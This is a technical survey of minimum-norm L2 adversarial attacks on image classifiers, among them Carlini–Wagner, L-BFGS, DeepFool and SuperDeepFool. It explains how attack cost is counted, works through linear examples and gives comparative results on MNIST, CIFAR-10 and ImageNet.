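# Minimum-norm L2 attacks on image classifiers and their efficiency

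## The minimum-norm problem and how attack cost is counted

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly in a way that makes a classifier mislabel it. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph that a network labels a curly-coated retriever before such a change and a microwave after it.

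A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. Researchers use the size of that change to measure robustness, since a classifier is harder to attack if only large changes cause errors. L2 attacks measure size by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and most of them use the classifier's gradients to guide the search. The first accurate L2 attacks needed tens of thousands of gradient computations per image. By 2021, a few hundred were usually enough, and often far fewer.

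### The classifier and the attacker

An image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier computes one score, or logit, for every class and predicts the class with the highest. For an image of true class y, the logit margin is

L = (logit of y) − (highest logit of any other class).

The classifier is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. Inputs with zero margin form the decision boundary.

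The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. In the usual "white-box" setting, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, which Rony and colleagues treat as the worst case for the defender. With this knowledge, the attacker can run a forward pass to compute the logits, then a backward pass to compute the gradient of the margin (or some other loss) with respect to the image. The margin's gradient measures how fast the margin would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The attack uses the gradient to adjust the image while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training uses the same method to adjust the weights.

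An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must reach a class the attacker has picked, so the smallest targeted perturbation is at least as large as the smallest untargeted one. Trying every class as a target also multiplies the work. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two kinds by aiming some runs at particular wrong classes only to steer the search, and counting any misclassification found along the way as a success.

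Nearly all the evidence comes from three data sets. MNIST contains small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images, also in ten classes, such as automobiles, birds and ships. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and the usual version has 1,000 classes.

### The smallest perturbation

Writing L(δ) for the margin of the perturbed image x + δ, the untargeted problem is

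minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to L(δ) < 0 and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The second condition applies to every pixel value and keeps the result a valid image. The perturbation that makes the network classify the retriever as a microwave has a norm of 0.7. The network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, about 268,000 values, so the root-mean-square change per value is about 0.0014, or about a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that the L2 norm is an imperfect measure of perceived similarity. They use it because it is common in computer vision and because finding a differentiable measure of perceived similarity remains an open problem.

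For a linear model with two classes the problem has an exact answer. Let

L(δ) = g(d − u·δ), with g = 2 and d = 0.5.

Here u is a vector of length 1 that points at the decision boundary, u·δ is the distance δ covers in that direction, and g sets how steeply the margin falls. We assume that the pixel limits do not constrain δ. Without a perturbation, the margin is 2 × 0.5 = 1. To bring it to zero, δ must satisfy u·δ = 0.5. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives u·δ ≤ ‖u‖‖δ‖ = ‖δ‖, so no perturbation shorter than 0.5 reaches the boundary. The perturbation δ = 0.5u does reach it, and extending it even slightly causes an error. The minimum norm is therefore 0.5.

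The same number comes from two quantities that an attacker can read off at the original image. The gradient of L with respect to δ is −2u, with norm 2, and

margin ÷ gradient norm = 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the general formula for a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b as δ = −f(x)w/‖w‖². Putting in f(x) = 1 and w = −2u gives 0.5u again. *DeepFool* (2015) describes the smallest perturbation geometrically as the perpendicular from the image to the boundary. The steepness g cancels out, so with g = 20 the margin would be 10 and the gradient norm 20, but the distance would still be 0.5. A large margin alone is therefore no evidence of robustness.

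Two features of this example disappear in a neural network. The first is convexity. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. The linear model's errors fill a half-space, which is convex, but adding one more class can make the set of errors non-convex. Suppose a linear model has a rival class on each side of the image. A long enough perturbation δ toward one of them causes an error, and so does −δ, but their midpoint is the zero perturbation, which leaves the image correctly classified. Deep networks have many classes and also curved boundaries. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that the problem may then have several local optima, which are perturbations that no small adjustment improves, though a smaller one exists elsewhere.

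Minimum-norm attacks also lose the easy projection step. To project a point onto a set is to move it to the nearest member of the set. For a norm ball, the set of all perturbations with norm at most ε, projection multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖ whenever ‖δ‖ exceeds ε. For the pixel limits, it clips each value to the range from 0 to 1. There is no similar shortcut for the set of misclassified images, because finding the member nearest to the original image is the problem the attack is trying to solve. The predicted label can't guide the search either, since it jumps from one class to another at the boundary and has no useful slope elsewhere, so attacks have to follow the margin or a similar loss instead.

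### The fixed-budget problem and projected gradient descent

Rony and colleagues call it an easier task to find the worst perturbation within a fixed region. A fixed-budget attack does this. The attacker chooses ε in advance and solves

minimise L(δ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

Misclassification has moved from the constraints into the objective, and both remaining constraints have simple projections. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack for training and testing robust networks. In its L2 form it runs as follows:

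1. Start from δ = 0 or from a random point in the norm ball.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient of L with respect to δ.
3. Divide the gradient by its L2 norm and move δ a distance α in the opposite direction.
4. If ‖δ‖ now exceeds ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖.
5. Clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping only moves values back towards the original image, so δ stays inside the ball.
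6. Return to the second step until the allotted number of steps runs out.

Mądry and colleagues worked mainly with the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, so their update used only the sign of each gradient component. Their update also raised the cross-entropy loss, whereas the version above lowers the margin. The loop is otherwise the same.

In the linear example with ε = 0.6, α = 0.25 and a start at zero, the first two steps take δ to 0.25u and then 0.5u, where the margins are 0.5 and 0. The third step would take δ to 0.75u, but the projection brings it back to 0.6u, where the margin is −0.2. The attack succeeds with a perturbation 20 per cent larger than necessary. Further steps will not shrink it, because the fixed-budget problem does not reward a smaller norm. With ε = 0.4, the attack ends at 0.4u with a margin of 0.2, and the attacker learns only that the attack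 failed.

The loss in a fixed-budget attack on a network is still non-convex in δ, and PGD can get stuck. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many distinct local maxima, but their loss values were close, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient methods solve the problem well in practice, though they allowed that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist. The experiment used L∞ balls, so it supports the same conclusion for L2 only by analogy.

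### The robustness curve

A fixed-budget attack on a set of test images gives one number, the share that the classifier still gets right at the chosen ε. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and from those distances anyone can work out the share at every ε without running the attack again. The robustness curve is

ρ(ε) = share of images whose smallest known misleading perturbation is larger than ε.

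Suppose a minimum-norm attack on five images returns the distances 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. The classifier gets the first image wrong without any perturbation, so the accuracy curve starts at 80 per cent. It falls to 60 per cent at ε = 0.3 and 20 per cent at ε = 1. If an attack finds nothing for an image, Pintor and colleagues record an infinite distance. Many papers report the median distance, which is the point where the curve passes 50 per cent. Since an attack can miss the smallest perturbation, the distances it finds are upper bounds on the true minimum distances, and the curve can overstate the classifier's robustness.

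The full curve matters because the curves of two models can cross, so which defence looks best can depend on the choice of ε. When Scionis and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under attack and then moved ε away from the usual L2 value of 0.5, 17 models shifted by at least five places.

Fixed-budget attacks can also produce a curve if they are run at several values of ε. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks, runs each fixed-budget attack inside a search over ε. For L2, the search starts at ε = 1, doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has bracketed the smallest ε that succeeds, and then bisects. It makes ten attempts per image, which together must fit within the compute limit that a minimum-norm attack has for a single run.

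### Steps, passes and run time

An attack's result depends on how much computation it uses. Mądry and colleagues measured the accuracy of one adversarially trained MNIST model as 93.2 per cent under PGD with 40 steps and a single start. With 100 steps and 20 starts, which takes 50 times as many gradients, the model's accuracy was 89.3 per cent at the same ε. Comparing two attacks therefore means little without knowing how much computation each used, and papers measure this in different units.

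A step is one update of the perturbation. It ordinarily takes one forward and one backward pass, so 1,000 steps make 2,000 passes. Rony and colleagues count gradient computations, while Pintor and colleagues count forward passes and call them queries, so both would count 1,000 for this run. Cinà and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues use "query" for a pass in either direction, so they would count 2,000. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows 1,000 steps under Pintor and colleagues' definition but only 500 under the other. The total of forward and backward passes is the safest common unit, because some attacks use many more passes in one direction than in the other. In the tests by Cinà and colleagues on CIFAR-10, one library's version of the DeepFool attack used 269 forward and 1,341 backward passes, while a version of the Brendel–Bethge attack, which moves along the decision boundary,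 used 624 forward and 36 backward. Counting passes in only one direction would heavily favour one of these attacks over the other.

Even the total number of passes leaves out the attack's own arithmetic and any inefficiency in its code. In the L2 tests on CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues timed APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, at 709 seconds for about 1,530 passes, while the attack by Rony and colleagues took 278 seconds for almost 2,000 passes. Differences in run time can also come from passes that were not counted. On one CIFAR-10 model, Pintor and colleagues measured 84 milliseconds per forward pass for the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and about 24 for the attack by Rony and colleagues. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack computes gradients for every output class, and a count of forward passes does not include that work.

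Run time depends on the model and the machine. With 100 gradients per image, Rony and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds to attack 1,000 MNIST images and 594 seconds for 1,000 ImageNet images. Each of the four groups that report the computation used by L2 attacks here had a different graphics card, from a GTX 1080 Ti in 2018 to an H100 in 2026. Run times are therefore comparable only within a paper and need to be reported alongside the number of passes.

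The computation spent on tuning is the easiest to overlook. For a fair comparison with the older Carlini–Wagner attack at 100 steps, Rony and colleagues searched a grid of five learning rates and seven penalty weights for it on each data set, while keeping the same settings for their own attack throughout. Their table still lists Carlini–Wagner at 100 gradients or fewer, which leaves out the search. In one comparison, Pintor and colleagues ran every attack 10 to 16 times on each image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the best result. At 1,000 forward passes per run, a distance reported at 1,000 passes actually took 10,000 to 16,000. The extra runs noticeably reduced the distances found by some attacks. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Carlini–Wagner found a median distance of 0.67 with settings chosen for each image and 0.86 with one setting for all images.

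## Penalising the norm: L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner

The first accurate L2 attacks moved the misclassification constraint into the loss. In its most common form, the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + C × (misclassification term), subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The misclassification term is high while the classifier is right and falls as the image approaches the wrong class. The weight C sets how much extra norm is worth adding for a given fall in that term. When C is zero, the best δ is zero, and when C is only slightly higher, the optimiser finds a small δ that doesn't change the label. Since nobody knows the right C in advance, the attack repeats the whole optimisation with different values.

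### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a penalty to show that barely visible perturbations could mislead image classifiers. For a target class t, their attack solves

minimise c‖δ‖₂ + loss(x + δ, t), subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to class t. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The constant c multiplies the norm, so increasing it has the opposite effect to increasing C. The paper describes a line search for the smallest c that succeeds, but with c in this position, the largest c that succeeds gives the smallest perturbation.

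L-BFGS is an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from the last few gradients, and its box-constrained version respects the pixel limits directly. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, argued that such a method suits the problem because the only variables are pixel values. They had 784 for MNIST and 146,523 for their ImageNet network, while training a network can involve hundreds of millions of weights. They put the constant on the misclassification term and spelled out the search:

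1. Start with a very small C and double it until the attack succeeds.
2. Take C = 0, which always fails, as the lower end of an interval and the successful C as the upper end.
3. Run L-BFGS at the midpoint for up to 150 iterations, starting from the perturbation that the previous run found.
4. Replace the upper end after a success and the lower end after a failure, and repeat until the interval is short enough.

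Szegedy and colleagues found a close adversarial example for every sample they tried on every network. They measured distortion as a root mean square over pixels, so for MNIST the L2 norm is 28 times their figure. Fooling a network with two hidden layers of 100 units took an average distortion of 0.058, or an L2 norm of about 1.6. They noted that the penalty method would find the exact minimum for a convex loss but only approximates it for a neural network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) called training on these examples impractical at the time because every training step would include a slow constrained optimisation.

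### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a 2017 conference paper, kept the penalty but changed the loss, the treatment of the pixel limits and the optimiser. In the untargeted form that Rony and colleagues give, the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + C × max(L(δ), −κ).

When κ = 0, the second term is a hinge that equals the logit margin while the classifier is right and zero once it is wrong. The original attack is targeted and replaces the margin with the highest non-target logit minus the target logit. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the hinge helps because, once the image has the label the attacker wants, only the distance remains to minimise.

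A positive κ makes the attack continue past the boundary until the margin reaches −κ. In the linear example from the previous section, where the margin is g(d − u·δ), this lengthens the perturbation from d to d + κ/g. With d = 0.5, g = 2 and κ = 1, the norm doubles from 0.5 to 1. Carlini and Wagner therefore set κ to zero when they measured distances. They used larger values to make examples that also fool a second network. The share of examples that transferred between two MNIST models trained on separate halves of the data rose steadily up to κ = 20, where it was close to 100 per cent.

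To keep pixels in range, the attack writes each pixel of the perturbed image as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimises w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid pixel and the optimiser needs no constraint. The price is uneven movement. A pixel of value v changes at the rate 2v(1 − v) as w changes, which is 0.5 for mid-grey and about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01. The same small step in w therefore moves the near-black pixel about 25 times less.

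Carlini and Wagner considered two alternatives to the tanh change of variables. Clipping the image after each step can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum between steps. Clipping inside the loss can leave a pixel stuck beyond the limit, where its gradient is zero. In their MNIST test with random target classes, clipping inside the loss gave perturbations 18 per cent larger than tanh did, but clipping after each step did slightly better than tanh. The change of variables is therefore convenient but not necessary for the attack's accuracy.

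The attack uses Adam, which sets the step for each variable from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took substantially longer. The attack searches over C, running Adam for each value, much as Tabacof and Valle did with L-BFGS. It can also restart from random points no farther from the original image than the best adversarial example so far, to reduce the chance of ending in a poor local optimum.

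### Logits in place of cross-entropy

An untargeted attack with cross-entropy works by lowering the log-probability of the true class. For two classes and a margin m, the slope of that log-probability in m is 1/(1 + eᵐ). At a margin of 10 the slope is about 0.000045, and at the boundary it is 0.5, which is 11,000 times steeper. A value of C large enough to move the image at the start is far too large near the boundary. The logit margin avoids this because its slope is constant in the linear example and changes much less in networks. On the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from the image to the adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9.

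*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) limits the objection to untargeted attacks. A targeted attack raises the log-probability of the target class, which is not flat at the original image. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses, all in targeted attacks, and called cross-entropy the worst performer, but their results fit this view better than that description. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, with perturbations about a quarter larger than those of the logit hinge, while a hinge on probabilities succeeded on only 44 per cent of random targets with the tanh variables.

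The strongest evidence for using a logit loss came from defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. Training divides the logits by a temperature, so the distilled network learns larger logits to compensate, and they stay large at test time, when the temperature returns to 1. At temperature 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average total logit size of 482, against 5.8 without distillation. The cross-entropy gradient became so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to zero, and L-BFGS could make no progress. L-BFGS worked again when they switched it to the logit loss.

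Carlini and Wagner's attack broke every distilled model. The mean distance to the nearest wrong class was 1.7 for the distilled model and 1.36 for the ordinary model on MNIST, and 0.36 and 0.17 respectively on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the distance had almost no correlation with distillation temperature. Most of the apparent protection came from steeper logits, which are equivalent to a larger g in the linear example.

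### The results that set the standard in 2017

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that the Inception v3 network classified correctly. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 99.5 and 80 per cent. On these two data sets they ran the attack against every wrong class and reported results for the easiest class, a random class and the hardest class. For ImageNet they estimated the easiest and hardest from 100 random classes. They compared their attack with DeepFool, an untargeted attack that steps towards a linear estimate of the decision boundary. The figures are mean L2 norms, and both attacks always succeeded.

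| Data set | Carlini–Wagner, easiest class | Random class | Hardest class | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

The attack became the standard for accuracy, but the comparison with DeepFool favours it in two ways. Taking the easiest of nine targets requires nine full attacks, while DeepFool needs one short run. Carlini and Wagner reported that their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks, but gave no exact times because they had optimised some implementations more than others. The fivefold gap on CIFAR-10 also depends on their own version of DeepFool. Rony and colleagues later trained a network of nearly the same design and ran a library version of DeepFool on it, which gave a mean L2 norm of 0.18, against 0.15 for Carlini–Wagner.

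### How large C must be in the linear example

The linear model shows what the search over C is looking for. As before, the best perturbation points along u, so it has the form δ = su, where s is its length. The attack then minimises

s² + C × max(g(d − s), 0).

Below the boundary, where s < d, the derivative is 2s − Cg. It is zero at s = Cg/2. If Cg/2 is less than d, the optimum stops there and the image keeps its correct label. If Cg/2 is at least d, the function falls all the way to the boundary and rises after it, so the optimum is s = d. The attack therefore needs

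C ≥ 2d/g.

When C equals the threshold, the optimum lies exactly on the boundary, and any further step causes a misclassification. For d = 0.5 and g = 2, the threshold is 0.5. With C = 0.25, the optimum is s = 0.25, where the margin is still 0.5. For g = 20, the threshold falls to 0.05, although the distance to the boundary is unchanged. An attacker can estimate the threshold from the original image as twice the margin divided by the squared gradient norm, which gives 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 in the first case and 2 × 10/400 = 0.05 in the second. In a network, the margin and gradient norm vary from image to image, and the estimate is accurate only to the extent that the margin is close to linear.

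Using the unsquared norm, as Szegedy and colleagues did, would change the threshold to 1/g, which still depends on the steepness but not on the distance.

Rony and colleagues recorded the best C that a nine-step Carlini–Wagner search found for each MNIST image. The values ran from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), a factor of more than 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed a higher C, which fits the formula, since this training is meant to increase d. But the histogram probably overstates how precisely C must be tuned for each image, because it shows the C of the most successful run, and in the linear example every C above the threshold has the same optimum.

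### When a large C makes the perturbation too large

In the linear example with an exact hinge, a large C doesn't add noise to the optimum. With g = 2, the optimum is 0.5 at both C = 0.5 and C = 50. Rony and colleagues write that if C is too large, the misclassification term dominates and the adversarial example contains more noise. In this example, any extra noise must come from something other than a change in the optimum.

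One reason the perturbation can be longer than necessary is that the attack stops too early. Suppose the attack uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, starts at s = 0 and keeps the smallest misclassified perturbation it visits. While the classifier is right, each step replaces s with 0.98s + 0.02C. Once the classifier is wrong, the hinge term is zero, so each step replaces s with 0.98s. At C = 50 the first step overshoots to s = 1, twice the necessary length, and each later step shortens the perturbation by only 2 per cent. Its length is still 0.68 after 20 steps and reaches 0.503 after 35.

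| C | Smallest successful norm after 20 steps | After 100 steps | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | none | 0.25, still classified correctly |
| 0.6 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With C just above the threshold, the attack is instead too slow. At C = 0.6 it crosses the boundary only at step 89. The best C for 20 steps is therefore well above the threshold, and it depends on the number of steps as well as on the image. At C = 50 the attack also never settles. It drifts back across the boundary, and the next step pushes it out to 1.48. Zhang and colleagues describe the same oscillation in Carlini–Wagner, where an attack with a high weight may reach the optimum but keeps crossing the boundary.

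The loss can also cause the excess. Without the hinge, the misclassification term keeps falling beyond the boundary, and the optimum is Cg/2 for every C. At C = 50 and g = 2 that is 50, a hundred times the necessary length, unless the pixel limits restrict it. Targeted cross-entropy flattens more gradually than a hinge, so it lies between the hinged and unhinged losses. In a two-class linear model with the same squared norm, its optimum is 0.5 at C = 1 and about 2.1 at C = 50, and extra steps will not shorten it.

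In a network, a large C can also increase the distance in a way that a linear model can't show. Carlini and Wagner argue that it makes the first steps greedy, so they follow the direction that lowers the misclassification term fastest and ignore distance. If the decision boundary is curved, these steps can lead to a part of it that is farther from the original image, and gradient descent may then stay near a poor local optimum. When Carlini and Wagner varied C from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST with the logit hinge, the attack rarely succeeded for C below 0.1. It always succeeded for C above 1, but the distances grew. Because they used the hinge, the loss can't explain this growth, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of greedy first steps from that of incomplete convergence.

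They addressed this by using the smallest C that works. In 70 per cent of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5 per cent of the one from the best C, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent.

### Nine searches of up to 10,000 steps

Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of search over C to compare losses. In the released attack, *l2 attack*, Carlini set nine rounds of 10,000 steps each, starting with C at 0.001. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also uses nine rounds and the same starting value, with initial bounds of 0 and 10¹⁰. After the first success, each round tries the midpoint between the highest failing C and the lowest successful one.

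The full setting allows 90,000 steps, or 180,000 passes, per image. Runs can stop early when the loss no longer improves. With this rule, Rony and colleagues counted an average of 54,007 gradients per image on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. Attacking their 1,000 ImageNet images took more than 35 hours. An epoch of adversarial training that attacked every MNIST training image this way would take roughly 54,000 times as much computation as an ordinary epoch.

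Many of those steps improve the result only slightly. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, Adam reached 95 per cent of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92 per cent of cases, and they ran 10,000 for completeness. The default in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* is five rounds of 1,000 steps. Attacks called "Carlini–Wagner" can therefore differ by a factor of 18 in their maximum number of steps.

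Cutting the budget to 100 steps is much more damaging. Rony and colleagues tried four rounds of 25 steps and a single round of 100 steps with one C for the whole data set, after tuning C and the learning rate for each case. The table gives median L2 norms for untargeted attacks.

| Data set | Nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps | Four rounds of 25 | One round of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.41 | 1.74 | 1.64 |
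| CIFAR-10 | 0.145 | 0.154 | 0.162 |
| ImageNet | 0.40 | 1.34 | 0.96 |

The perturbations are only 6 to 12 per cent larger on CIFAR-10, but two to three times as large on ImageNet. Shortening the attack does more harm when the target class is difficult. On MNIST, the full attack reached every target class for all the images, while four short rounds did so for 70 per cent of images and the single round for 32 per cent.

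The linear example suggests why splitting 100 steps into short rounds works badly. At C = 0.6, the attack fails after 20 steps although the weight is high enough, so the search raises C unnecessarily. The next round overshoots and ends before it can shrink the perturbation. A higher learning rate reaches the boundary sooner but, according to a comment in Carlini's code, converges to less accurate results.

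A single long round avoids this mistake but requires using the same C for every image. The tuned values of C for 100 steps were 1 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on ImageNet. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that one round of 100 steps succeeded on 87 per cent of images, against 99 per cent for five rounds of 20 steps. The single round had a lower mean distance, at 0.38 against 0.56, but that mean excludes the images on which it failed.

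Zhang and colleagues also concluded that no single weight works across ImageNet, whereas Rony and colleagues had a 100 per cent success rate there with C = 1. However, the median perturbation in that run was 2.4 times that of the full search, so success rate is a weak test. Later attacks avoid the repeated rounds by adjusting C within a single run or, as Rony and colleagues do, by removing the penalty.

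## Stepping to a linear estimate of the decision boundary

The Carlini–Wagner attack uses most of its steps to find how far to move the image. In a linear model, that distance is simply the margin divided by the gradient norm. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image by that distance, and repeats. It needs only a few steps, but its perturbation can be much longer than necessary. SuperDeepFool, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) and the Brendel–Bethge attack use the same linear estimate and add a correction that keeps the result close to the original image.

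### DeepFool

Let y be the label that the classifier gives the original image. For every other class k, let Lₖ be the logit of y minus the logit of k. DeepFool runs as follows:

1. Run a forward pass on the current image and stop if the label is no longer y.
2. Compute the gradient ∇Lₖ for every class k other than y.
3. Estimate the distance to each class's boundary as Lₖ/‖∇Lₖ‖₂ and select the class with the smallest estimate.
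4. Add −(Lₖ/‖∇Lₖ‖₂²)∇Lₖ to the image. If Lₖ were linear, this would put the image exactly on the boundary.
5. Return to the first step.

The steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it, so the attack finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02.

In the linear example, the first step is 0.5u, the exact minimum. The overshoot lengthens it to 0.51u, where the margin is −0.02. Since the steepness of the margin cancels out, DeepFool needs neither a penalty weight nor a learning rate.

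The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest decision boundary. Suppose the margin against class A is 1 with a gradient norm of 2, and the margin against class B is 1.5 with a gradient norm of 5. The estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so DeepFool steps towards B although A has the higher score. Comparing the distances requires a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes.

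*DeepFool* reports that the attack typically fooled a network in fewer than three steps. Its perturbations were 4 to 23 per cent smaller than those from the developers' own runs of the L-BFGS attack on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and L-BFGS took at least 30 times as long. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, produced perturbations 13 and 25 times as large as DeepFool's on two ImageNet networks. That comparison favours DeepFool, because the fast gradient sign method used one step size for all images, chosen to fool 90 per cent of them.

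### Why DeepFool misses the nearest point

Each DeepFool step moves the current image the shortest distance to the estimated boundary. The step doesn't measure the distance from the original image, and the attack stops as soon as the image is misclassified. *DeepFool* describes the method as greedy and gives no guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation.

A curved boundary in two dimensions is enough to show the problem. Let a and b be the changes to two pixel values, ignore the pixel limits, and let the margin be

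L(a, b) = 1 − a − ab.

At the original image the margin is 1 and the gradient is (−1, 0). DeepFool steps to (1, 0), where the margin is zero, and the overshoot takes it to (1.02, 0). But the boundary bends towards the original image as b increases, and its nearest point is (0.724, 0.380), at a distance of 0.818. DeepFool's perturbation is 25 per cent too long because it kept the direction set by the gradient at the original image.

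A DeepFool step can also land well past the boundary. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) shrank DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and checked whether they still fooled a ResNet-18 network. Most could be shortened by about 10 per cent before they stopped working, though DeepFool deliberately overshoots by only 2 per cent.

### The parallel-to-normal condition and SuperDeepFool

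At the nearest point of a smooth boundary, the perturbation must be parallel to the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Otherwise, moving the perturbed image along the boundary could shorten the perturbation. The margin's gradient gives the normal, so an attacker can check this condition with one backward pass. In the curved example, the normal at (1, 0) points along (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the perturbation, so (1, 0) is not the nearest point.

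Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of this angle, which is 1 when the two directions are the same. DeepFool averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small CIFAR-10 network, but 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on the larger WRN-28-10.

SuperDeepFool adds a projection to correct the direction:

1. Run DeepFool from the current image until the label changes.
2. At that point, compute w, the gradient of the margin between the original class and the new one.
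3. Replace the perturbation δ with its projection onto w, which is (δ·w/‖w‖₂²)w.
4. If the classifier is right again, return to the first step. Otherwise stop.

The projection makes the perturbation parallel to w and multiplies its length by the cosine of the angle between them, so it never lengthens the perturbation. In the curved example, it changes the perturbation from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The margin there is 0.25, so the classifier is correct again and DeepFool resumes in a better direction. One step moves the perturbation to (0.65, 0.55), just past the boundary. The table shows the point DeepFool reaches in each round, without the 2 per cent overshoot.

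| Round | Perturbation | L2 norm | Cosine with the normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0.707 |
| 2 | (0.650, 0.550) | 0.851 | 0.954 |
| 3 | (0.758, 0.319) | 0.823 | 0.992 |
| 4 | (0.710, 0.408) | 0.819 | 0.999 |
| Nearest point | (0.724, 0.380) | 0.818 | 1 |

In this example every projected point falls just short of the boundary, so the stopping rule never applies and an implementation needs a cap on the number of rounds. It must also keep the best error found so far.

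Without pixel limits, the parallel-to-normal condition is necessary for a minimum but does not guarantee one. If the margin is instead 1 − a − b², DeepFool again steps to (1, 0), but the normal there is now parallel to the perturbation. The projection changes nothing, so SuperDeepFool stops at a distance of 1, even though the boundary also passes through (0.5, 0.707), at a distance of 0.866. When pixel limits restrict the perturbation, the condition can also fail at the true minimum. These limits often apply on MNIST, where many pixels are already fully black.

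Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary under certain conditions, and that repeated projections converge either to a parallel perturbation or to zero. They have no proof for alternating the two, and chose the schedule by experiment. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool alone had a median norm of 0.15. Adding one projection after every DeepFool step reduced it to 0.13, while adding three gave 0.14. Waiting until DeepFool had found an error before projecting once gave 0.10. They call this version SuperDeepFool.

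### SuperDeepFool's results

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared SuperDeepFool with FAB and three attacks explained in later sections: DDN, by Rony and colleagues; FMN, by Pintor and colleagues; and ALMA, which adjusts a penalty weight during the run. They gave the four comparison attacks 100 or 1,000 steps and reported the better result. Each cell shows the median L2 norm, with the average number of gradients per image in brackets.

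| Attack | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18, adversarial training | ImageNet, ResNet-50, ordinary training | ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarial training | MNIST, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | not reported | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) | 5.31 (43) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.73 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) | 1.46 (1,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.81 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) |
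| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.77 (210) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) | 3.34 (10,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.68 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) | 1.26 (1,000) |
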